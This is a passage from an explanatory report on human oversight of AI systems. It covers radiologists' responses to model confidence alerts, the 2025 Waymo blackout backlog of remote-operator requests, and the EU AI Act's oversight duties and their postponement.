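For each X-ray, the radiologists first rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the patient had a lung opacity suspicious for pneumonia. They then saw the model's answer and rated the same statement again. In each set of nine images, the model's confidence was ordinary for five (between 69% and 87%), very high for two (96% and 99%) and very low for two (51% and 56%). The model was right about only one image in each of these pairs. Every image with an alert had a counterpart without one. The model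 gave the same answer for both images with similar confidence, and was either right about both or wrong about both.

Radensky and colleagues measured how much closer each radiologist moved to the correct answer after seeing the model's answer. They compared this movement between the matched images with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. They corrected the p-values for running four tests.

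| Model's answer | Confidence | $V$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 6 | 0.69 |
| Wrong | High | 3 | 0.93 |
| Wrong | Low | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Right | Low | 10.5 | 1.0 |

None of the differences was significant. The radiologists also showed no significant preference for the aid with alerts ($V = 24$, $p = 0.44$), although its median rating was 4 out of 7 and the other aid's was 3.

### Why the null result settles little

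Radensky and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that radiologists could interpret the flagged confidence values without an alert. A radiologist who sees 51% on a scale that starts at 50% hardly needs a coloured box to know that the model is unsure. An alert might add more with a model that is rarely confident, for which 78% would be unusually high. The experiment therefore tested whether an alert adds anything to a visible number. The icing study tested something different, because its comparison group saw no current confidence.

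The second is that the images were easy. Two experienced radiologists labelled 92 candidate images, but their labels matched each other and the original labels so rarely that the researchers called in two more. The researchers kept 35 images on which all five experts agreed, including six for which they had reversed the model's answer. Requiring agreement made the correct answers trustworthy but removed the ambiguous images on which a doctor is most likely to need advice. On the images with extreme confidence, the participants' first answers were right seven times out of eight on average.

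Radiologists can be much easier to mislead than this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A working alert could have prevented many of these errors.

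The third explanation is that the alerts were more concise than in the first study, and perhaps too subtle to have an effect.

The test statistics also call for caution because they imply that no more than about eight of the 33 radiologists showed any difference between the matched images in each comparison. The Wilcoxon test excludes radiologists who show no difference, ranks the remaining differences, and adds up the ranks in one direction to get $V$. If all 33 had shown a difference and the alerts had no effect, $V$ would have been around 280. The actual values were 3 to 10.5, and values that low can have such high p-values only if the test ranked very few differences.

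So few radiologists showed a difference that the test had almost no chance of finding an effect. After the correction for four tests, at least eight radiologists must show a difference for a result to be significant, even if all the differences are in the same direction. The data do suggest that these alerts rarely changed a radiologist's answer on easy images when the confidence was shown.

These comparisons cannot rule out a benefit large enough to matter in a hospital, because each included only 33 judgements with an alert. If alerts prevented one wrong diagnosis in every 50 judgements, they would prevent fewer than one, on average, in a sample of that size. The study did not test alerts about unusual inputs.

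### More information, more agreement

In a larger study, *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested how 175 adults responded to information about a model. Participants were asked to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Depending on the question, they received no advice, a model's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with four short videos that were either optional or mandatory. The videos covered the model's training data, design, accuracy on similar images and numerical output for the question, such as the probability it gave each animal.

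Half of the recommendations were wrong. Some of the wrong ones, which Suresh and colleagues called abnormal, came with a visible sign of trouble, either a dark, blurry or otherwise flawed photograph or two low and nearly equal probabilities.

| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Correct answers with right advice | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice, normal case | 15.4% | 30.3% |
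| Rejected wrong advice, abnormal case | 28.4% | 40.6% |

Radensky and colleagues' summary of this experiment says that information about training data or probabilities did not improve accuracy on abnormal cases, but that participants were less likely to follow wrong advice on them. The results do not support the conclusion that the information made people more careful, though the summary could easily be read that way. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected wrong advice was automatically correct, and information that made people reject it more often would have raised their accuracy.

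The lower figures for following advice come from comparing abnormal cases with normal ones. People rejected wrong advice more often when the case was abnormal, but the videos did not increase this effect. On the crowd questions, participants who had to watch the videos followed the recommendations 8 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. People who watched the videos also tended to agree more with wrong advice on abnormal cases, even when a video showed very low probabilities, though this difference was not significant.

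The same video could affect people differently. In the animal task, participants who did well on a test of mathematics and logic tended to reject abnormal wrong advice more often after seeing the probabilities, while those who did badly tended to accept it more often. Only two changes were significant. People with high mathematics and medium machine-learning scores rejected the advice more often in the animal task, and people with low scores on both rejected it less often in the crowd task. Still, the pattern suggests that designers should not assume a low probability will make everyone cautious.

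### Unfamiliar cases without an alert

The doctors in Radensky's study often responded to an unusual-input alert by ignoring the model. Whether ignoring it helps depends on how well they do without it. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) measured how well people and models do on unfamiliar cases, but people in that study received no alert.

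Three experiments each had 1,296 online workers as participants. In two of them, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial or commit another crime within two years. The models were trained only on older defendants, so those under 25 or 26 were unfamiliar. In the third, participants guessed a person's profession from a biography, and the unfamiliar biographies were shorter than any in the training data. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of people without help and of the model alone.

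| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models did worse on unfamiliar cases in every task, but they were still better than people at guessing professions. On short biographies, people relying on their own judgment were right about 68% of the time, and would have been right about 77% of the time if they had always followed the model. For young defendants, the two approaches would have been almost equally accurate. A hospital would need to compare doctors' accuracy with the model's on unfamiliar images before advising doctors to disregard it on them, and the result might differ between radiologists and other physicians.

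Liu and colleagues expected people with a model's help to outperform the model on unfamiliar cases. The assisted participants never did so by a significant margin, though the gap between them and the model was smaller than on familiar cases. In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model roughly 10 percentage points less often when the defendant was young. Participants who never saw the model's predictions also agreed with it less often on these cases, so the drop cannot come only from people sensing that the model was unreliable and distrusting its advice.

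### Studies with working detectors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Radensky's experiment with a working OOD detector in place of hand-picked cases. Recent medical work has concentrated on the detectors themselves. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a monitor for commercial AI products that detect bleeding in the brain. The monitor uses an ensemble of models and needs no access to the product's internal workings. On 2,919 scans, it assigned each of the product's predictions a confidence level and suggested a different action for each level.

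*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* applied OOD detectors to routine scans from a cancer centre that uses a model to outline the liver. Routine scans are a more realistic source of unusual cases than scans a researcher has selected, but the evaluation was retrospective, so no alert could affect how a doctor used the outlines.

Other tests are much easier. In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), a detector separated 50 brain scans from 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays, with 99% accuracy, raising one false alarm and missing none of the other images. A doctor could tell a photograph from a brain scan without an alert. The test did not include damaged MRI images or brain scans from other kinds of machine, which are harder to detect.

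*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines an automatic counterpart of the odd-explanation alert. It measures how strongly a saliency map concentrates on the relevant part of the body, compared with a map spread evenly over the image. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities reported by two classifiers were false, but this check cannot catch a false finding if the model highlights a plausible place.

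Two studies come closer to showing how people respond. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) combined tests of real detectors with an online survey, in which participants found predictions with a low "confidence score" less trustworthy and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans, with and without a display of the model's computed uncertainty. With the display, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7, among resident physicians, who are still in training.

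Like the doctor who felt more confident after a warning, these physicians trusted a model more when they could see its uncertainty. The averages do not show whether the extra trust was deserved. Well-calibrated trust would rise for good outlines and fall for bad ones, and a faster review is an improvement only if the physicians still find the errors.

Hospitals could also use a model's uncertainty without showing anyone an alert. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Dutch study that tested this idea retrospectively on more than 40,000 breast-screening exams. The model decided alone when it was certain, and radiologists read the rest. RSNA reports that the model was certain about 38% of exams, and that the strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for standard reading by two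 radiologists. This approach avoids misread alerts, but if the model is wrongly certain about an unfamiliar image, no radiologist will see it.

All of these experiments were too short to show how doctors' responses change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an aid for finding blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the aid reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the aid was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. A warning that makes radiologists hesitate in a 20-minute survey would also need to work after they have spent two years agreeing with the system.

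## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: many requests to operators at once

Unlike the radiologists, who judged one X-ray at a time, remote staff at a robotaxi company answer requests from a whole fleet. A single event can cause hundreds of cars to send requests at once. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals.

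*Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes a car first sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it should go. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road for a reply, which added to the congestion.

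Waymo has not said that an OOD detector raised these requests, which may have come from a fixed rule, a low confidence value or some other check. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, released with one from the trucking company Aurora (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars ask for help in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed. But a similar backlog can form in any system that refers uncertain situations to people, whatever triggers the referral.

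### From the first dark signals to the suspension of service

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. A car that asks for confirmation at a dark signal waits until somebody answers. San Francisco's police, fire and emergency departments responded through the city's transport agency, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the filings give this timeline:

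| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
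| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

Waymo does not explain why the requests rose five hours after the first signals failed. The sun sets just before 5 p.m. in San Francisco in late December, and darkness may have made the unlit signals harder for the cars to interpret, but this is only a guess.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, workers had to retrieve it.

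The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42. The true total was probably higher, because city staff were busy with the emergency and did not record every case.

Two days after the blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a legal comment published by Stanford, considered that possibility and two others. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests once there were too many. Waymo's later account at least partly supports the last explanation. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF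 Power Outage* reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure".

A slow answer may have been worse than a lost connection. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. The connection apparently still worked at the dark signals, so the cars waited where they were.

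Smith argues that this behaviour affects how regulators should classify the cars. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopped state while it waits for help is at level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system can depend on a person to take over.

### Why staffing for average demand fails

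Suppose a company has 600 cars and each asks for help once every 20 minutes on average. Staff then receive an average of 30 requests a minute. If they can answer 40 a minute and the cars ask independently, more than 40 requests arrive in only about one minute in 30, and the small backlog usually clears soon.

A blackout removes that independence because every car in the area meets dark signals. If each car asks every ten minutes instead, 60 requests arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 requests are waiting, and the last of them waits five minutes for an answer. Even if demand then returns to 30 a minute, staff can reduce the backlog by only ten a minute, so clearing it takes another 20 minutes.

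In a longer blackout the queue eventually stops growing, because a car that is waiting cannot reach the next dark signal and ask again. With $N$ cars that each drive for $d$ minutes between requests, and staff who answer $c$ requests a minute, the average wait $w$ settles where requests arrive as fast as staff can answer them:

$$\frac{N}{d + w} = c$$

If each of 600 cars drives for ten minutes between requests and operators answer 40 requests a minute, $w$, the time a car stands still per request, is five minutes. A third of the fleet is then standing still at any moment for as long as the blackout lasts.

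Better software can make a company more vulnerable to a surge of requests. Suppose the fleet doubles to 1,200 cars, but each car normally needs help half as often. Normal demand is still 30 requests a minute, so the company sees no reason to hire more operators. But if a blackout still makes every car request help after ten minutes of driving, the wait rises from five minutes to 20, and two-thirds of the cars are stopped at any given time.

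Waymo's planning has some of these features. The company says in its letter that it sets staffing based on projected trips and on request rates by city and time of day, and that requests per mile have fallen. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but that average describes ordinary days and doesn't show how long a car would wait in a blackout.

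Waymo assigns each request to someone certified for that type of task, so not all of the staff on duty can help in a surge. The order in which they answer requests also matters. Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the blocked cars doesn't free them while the car at the front of the line is still waiting. If the blocked cars also send requests because they are stuck, the queue grows further. In the first example, 15 extra requests a minute would raise the backlog after ten minutes from 200 to 350 and the wait for the last request from five minutes to almost nine.

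The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFMTA counted 31 calls from dispatchers, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At the time, the city's emergency number was receiving about 40% more calls than usual.

### One car's brief doubt and the fleet's lasting problem

A car that reaches a dark traffic signal hesitates, gets confirmation, crosses and drives normally again, so each crossing looks like a one-off disruption. But for the fleet, the power failure was a lasting change, from noon into the night. Treating each crossing as a separate event hides that change, much as resetting the braking system's running sum after each alert hides a continuing decline.

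Waymo's remote staff were also badly placed to notice the pattern. Each person answers a request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to receive the next one from a different car, so nobody watches particular cars. Someone who confirms three dark traffic signals in a row may suspect a power failure, but can't tell how far it extends without a count of requests across the whole pool.

The running sum from the braking system could do this with requests per minute instead of camera frames. Suppose a fleet normally sends two dark-signal requests a minute, and the sum has an allowance of three and an alarm level of 20. If one broken signal produces eight requests in a minute, the sum rises by three and returns to zero in the next normal minute. If a blackout produces 12 requests a minute, the sum rises by seven each minute and triggers the alert in the third.

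Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in dark-signal requests. It has not published the threshold, but an alert in the first few minutes after 5 p.m. would have come most of an hour before the suspension at 5:55. Counting every dark signal that cars encounter, including those they cross without sending a request, might give an earlier warning, because signals had been failing since noon.

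### Fewer requests, fewer human checks

Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about regional outages. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, so the cars send fewer requests. In the example with 600 cars, cutting blackout requests from 60 to 30 a minute would prevent the queue.

Knowing about the outage makes it easier to tell whether a signal that looks dark is really out. On an ordinary day, the car's cameras may have failed to see a working light, perhaps because of glare. In a known blackout, the signal is much more likely to be out. But the remote check also covers whether it is safe to enter the intersection, and knowing about the outage does not show whether cross traffic will stop or whether a police officer is directing cars by hand, as police were at some intersections that day.

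The harm from dropping the checks depends on how often they prevent a mistake. If, for example, cars asked for confirmation at 700 of 7,000 dark signals and staff held them back at seven, dropping the checks would leave those seven decisions to the cars alone. Waymo has not published the real numbers. It describes the checks as a precaution from its early deployment that it is now adapting to a larger fleet.

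A mistake in marking the area would affect many cars at once. If power returned to some streets before anyone updated the map, cars there might expect dark signals where the lights were working. They would still have their cameras, but fewer would request help from a person when the camera images didn't match the map.

Human checks can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo and the other companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice.

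Other companies describe responses that keep the checks. Aurora says if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them or reduce the number of available robotaxis. In the example, taking 200 of the 600 cars off the road would cut demand from 60 requests a minute to 40, which the staff could handle. But the cars would have to leave before they got stuck. Waymo's suspension at 5:55 did not clear the streets at once, and most of the incident reports came afterwards.

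### Disclosures, rules and later incidents in 2026

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that on 9 January Waymo refused to tell the utilities commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figures three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, its representatives apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems and more training for hotline staff. According to SFCTA, they still would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation or say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic.

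Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. Without those rates, nobody outside the companies can calculate how large a surge in requests their staff could handle. The office has announced legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delays, and reporting. A limit on connection delays would not have prevented the backlog in San Francisco, because Waymo's signals take only about 150 to 250 milliseconds to travel one way and the cars were waiting for a person to become free.

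California's new rules address the hotline more directly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can order vehicles out of an area electronically. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The limit covers calls from people, so a car at a dark signal could still wait much longer for a response. Waymo opposed a separate proposal to set a response time for passengers who call customer support, arguing that staffing needs will change as its fleet grows and its cars improve.

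San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with fleet size and are tested in exercises with city agencies. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, similarly proposed in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that companies meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Such requirements would address the weakness in the 1,200-car example, where staffing looked adequate until every car needed help.

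On 4 July, three days after the emergency rules took effect, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. As in the blackout, many cars had trouble at the same time, but an alert that counts requests about dark traffic signals would not detect a traffic jam.

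In November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions no requests to remote staff in these cases. More staff would not help if a car drives into a closed lane without sending them a request.

That month Waymo also paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it announced a pause across the Bay Area ahead of more storms forecast for Thanksgiving (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A company can use a forecast to remove its cars before they need help, but it has no such warning of a substation fire.

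## What European law asks of the person overseeing the system

An inspector can measure compliance with California's 30-second limit for answering calls from first responders. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, covers human oversight in much more general terms. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, and fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys an AI aid for reading chest X-rays, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the person overseeing the system.

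### Five abilities

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the system must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies each of the five to an X-ray aid that raises OOD alerts.

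| The overseer must be able to | A possible design for the X-ray aid | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | An alert on images unlike the training data | How many unfamiliar images the detector must catch, and how many false alerts are acceptable |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder that readers tend to accept the aid's answer | Whether readers must actually accept fewer wrong answers |
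| Interpret the output correctly | Wording that separates "unfamiliar image" from "wrong answer" | How the provider shows that readers understand the wording |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A diagnosis field that the radiologist fills in independently | How much time or evidence the radiologist needs |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A switch that turns the aid off | Which alerts justify stopping |

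A provider doesn't have to use an OOD detector. It is only one way to help people notice anomalies, and it cannot reveal all "unexpected performance" by itself.

The last duty is easy to meet in radiology, where the doctor can switch off the aid and read the image without it. On a motorway or during a landing, a stop button is useful only if the designer has worked out what a safe state would be.

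Among high-risk systems, Article 14 sets a specific verification procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

### What the provider must disclose

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to supply clear instructions for use. These must state the aid's intended purpose, its measured and expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If the aid's model was trained only on adults' X-rays, those circumstances would include children's X-rays and probably images from unfamiliar scanners. The instructions must also cover the oversight measures, the maintenance schedule and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

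Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the practitioner newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, concludes that a single evaluation before release is not enough to comply. A provider would therefore need to keep checking the aid as patients and equipment change.

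Article 13 refers to the system's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the provider must publish separate figures for the detector. A hospital would need those figures. Suppose a department reads 200 X-rays a day, two of which are unfamiliar. A detector with a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 11 alerts a day, and on average fewer than one would be correct. With the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about three. The provider of either detector could truthfully claim that it warns of unfamiliar images, and the Act sets no false-alarm limit that would rule out the first.

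### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It does not prescribe a course or an examination. For the X-ray aid, sensible training would use real alerts, including false ones, and explain that the absence of an alert does not confirm the diagnosis. The overseer also needs authority because a junior doctor who recognises a bad output may still hesitate to overrule it.

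An organisational chart does not prove that anyone is overseeing the system, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article recommends that deployers document who reviews the outputs, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, where they escalate a problem and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For OOD alerts, the hospital would have to decide in advance whether the operator should call a colleague after one alert or only after several in a day.

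The hospital must also make sure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as it controls those data. If the aid is meant for adults, a run of alerts on children's X-rays may mean that staff are using it on the wrong patients. In that case the hospital needs to change how it uses the aid, and the model may not need repair.

Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A rise in OOD alerts does not by itself establish such a risk, because the shift in the inputs may be harmless. Article 26 sets no threshold for suspension, so the hospital has to decide how many alerts should prompt a check of the system's outputs against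 confirmed diagnoses.

A hospital that uses the system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is long enough to investigate a problem that lasted a week. But if image quality declines slowly over a year, a hospital that deletes its logs after six months will have no record of the scores from before the decline.

The Act also leaves open how many systems one person may oversee and how quickly that person must respond. "Necessary" support could include enough staff for a surge in requests like the one at Waymo, but a company could argue that staffing for an ordinary day is enough.

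### The timetable after the Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 without changing them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
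|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The X-ray aid belongs in the second row if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. The rules could still change before 2028, because the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. This power covers Articles 13 to 15 but not Article 26, so the provider's duties for the aid might shrink while the hospital's would remain.

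Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that sells the first unit of an X-ray aid in July 2028 can keep selling the same design after August without meeting the new requirements. Adding a better OOD detector might count as a significant change, which would give the provider a reason to keep a weak one. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

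The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already applied to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to help develop their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Until Article 26 applies, the AI Act therefore does not require a hospital to show that a particular radiologist is competent to oversee the aid.

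### Standards that could supply the missing numbers

The European Parliament and Council give the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. These standards are meant to cover human oversight, among other subjects. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. A standard could therefore specify how to report false alarms or how to test whether users understand an alert, although the Act specifies neither.

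The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. In May, two other drafts had reached the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment on them: the companion standard on logging (CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and the standard on risk management (CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

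The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. Portail Qualité lists it as published, but the June catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marked it "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so it would not determine what information a radiologist should get from an alert.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organisations, decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If the oversight standard skips the vote, someone who objects that the draft lacks a test with users may not be able to change the first edition.

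The Commission is also due to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, and by 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a *Human oversight guideline* to help with Article 14. The guideline refers to the Act's text of June 2024, but the Omnibus did not change Article 14.

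### Aircraft and weld inspection

A camera-guided landing system would be subject to these duties only indirectly. Aviation falls under Section B of Annex I, to which most of the Act does not apply. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account when it adopts rules for AI safety components under the EU's aviation regulation. The Omnibus extended this obligation to more parts of the aviation regulation, but the obligation does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26. An airline's duty to train pilots to use the system would have to come from aviation law.

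Article 14 does not mention runtime monitors or trials with users, so taking it into account would not by itself require a manufacturer to show that pilots understand an "unfamiliar image" alert. That requirement would have to come from aviation rules or from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft. The Omnibus lets member states permit optional real-world tests of such products to check whether they meet Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer could use these to test an alert with crews.

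Renault's weld inspection is a less clear case. The Omnibus's definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A missed defect in a rear axle could endanger people, although the model inspects the axle and is not part of the car. If the inspection system counts as machinery, its requirements will come through machinery law, which the Omnibus also moved to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

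### Can a law require good oversight?

Critics object that the Act depends on abilities people may not have. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that legislators rely on oversight to reduce risks when "there is no evidence that it actually works". IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a concern that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached its result.

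Confidence displays helped both the pilots in the icing study and the robot operators, so "no evidence" is too strong. But confidence alerts did not measurably help radiologists, and some doctors misread other alerts. The critics are right that putting a person in charge and showing them an alert does not reliably produce good oversight.

The best defence of Article 14 is that it makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, as well as putting a person in charge. If radiologists keep misreading an alert, a regulator can treat the wording as a design fault and require the provider to fix it. Otherwise, the radiologists might be blamed. On this view, experiments in which people oversee AI badly support this duty, because how well people oversee AI also depends on the design of the display.

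This defence is persuasive only if somebody checks the result. A provider could supply a stop button, a paragraph about automation bias and a training video, and claim to have "enabled" oversight without watching a radiologist use the aid. The word "effectively" in Article 14 supports a stricter reading, in which the provider needs evidence that oversight works. However, the article does not specify what evidence would count. The duty on automation bias is especially weak because it requires only awareness, and a doctor who knows about the bias may still give in to it.

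A provider could cheaply test whether radiologists understand the alert by showing it to 30 of them from different hospitals and asking each what it means. If only 90% of radiologists understood it, the chance of all 30 answering correctly would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so a perfect result would be good evidence that the true share is higher. Testing whether the alert improves diagnoses would take many more people and images, because the alert can help only when the aid is wrong and the radiologist would otherwise have followed it. Article 14 does not expressly require either test, but a hospital could make the first a condition of purchase.
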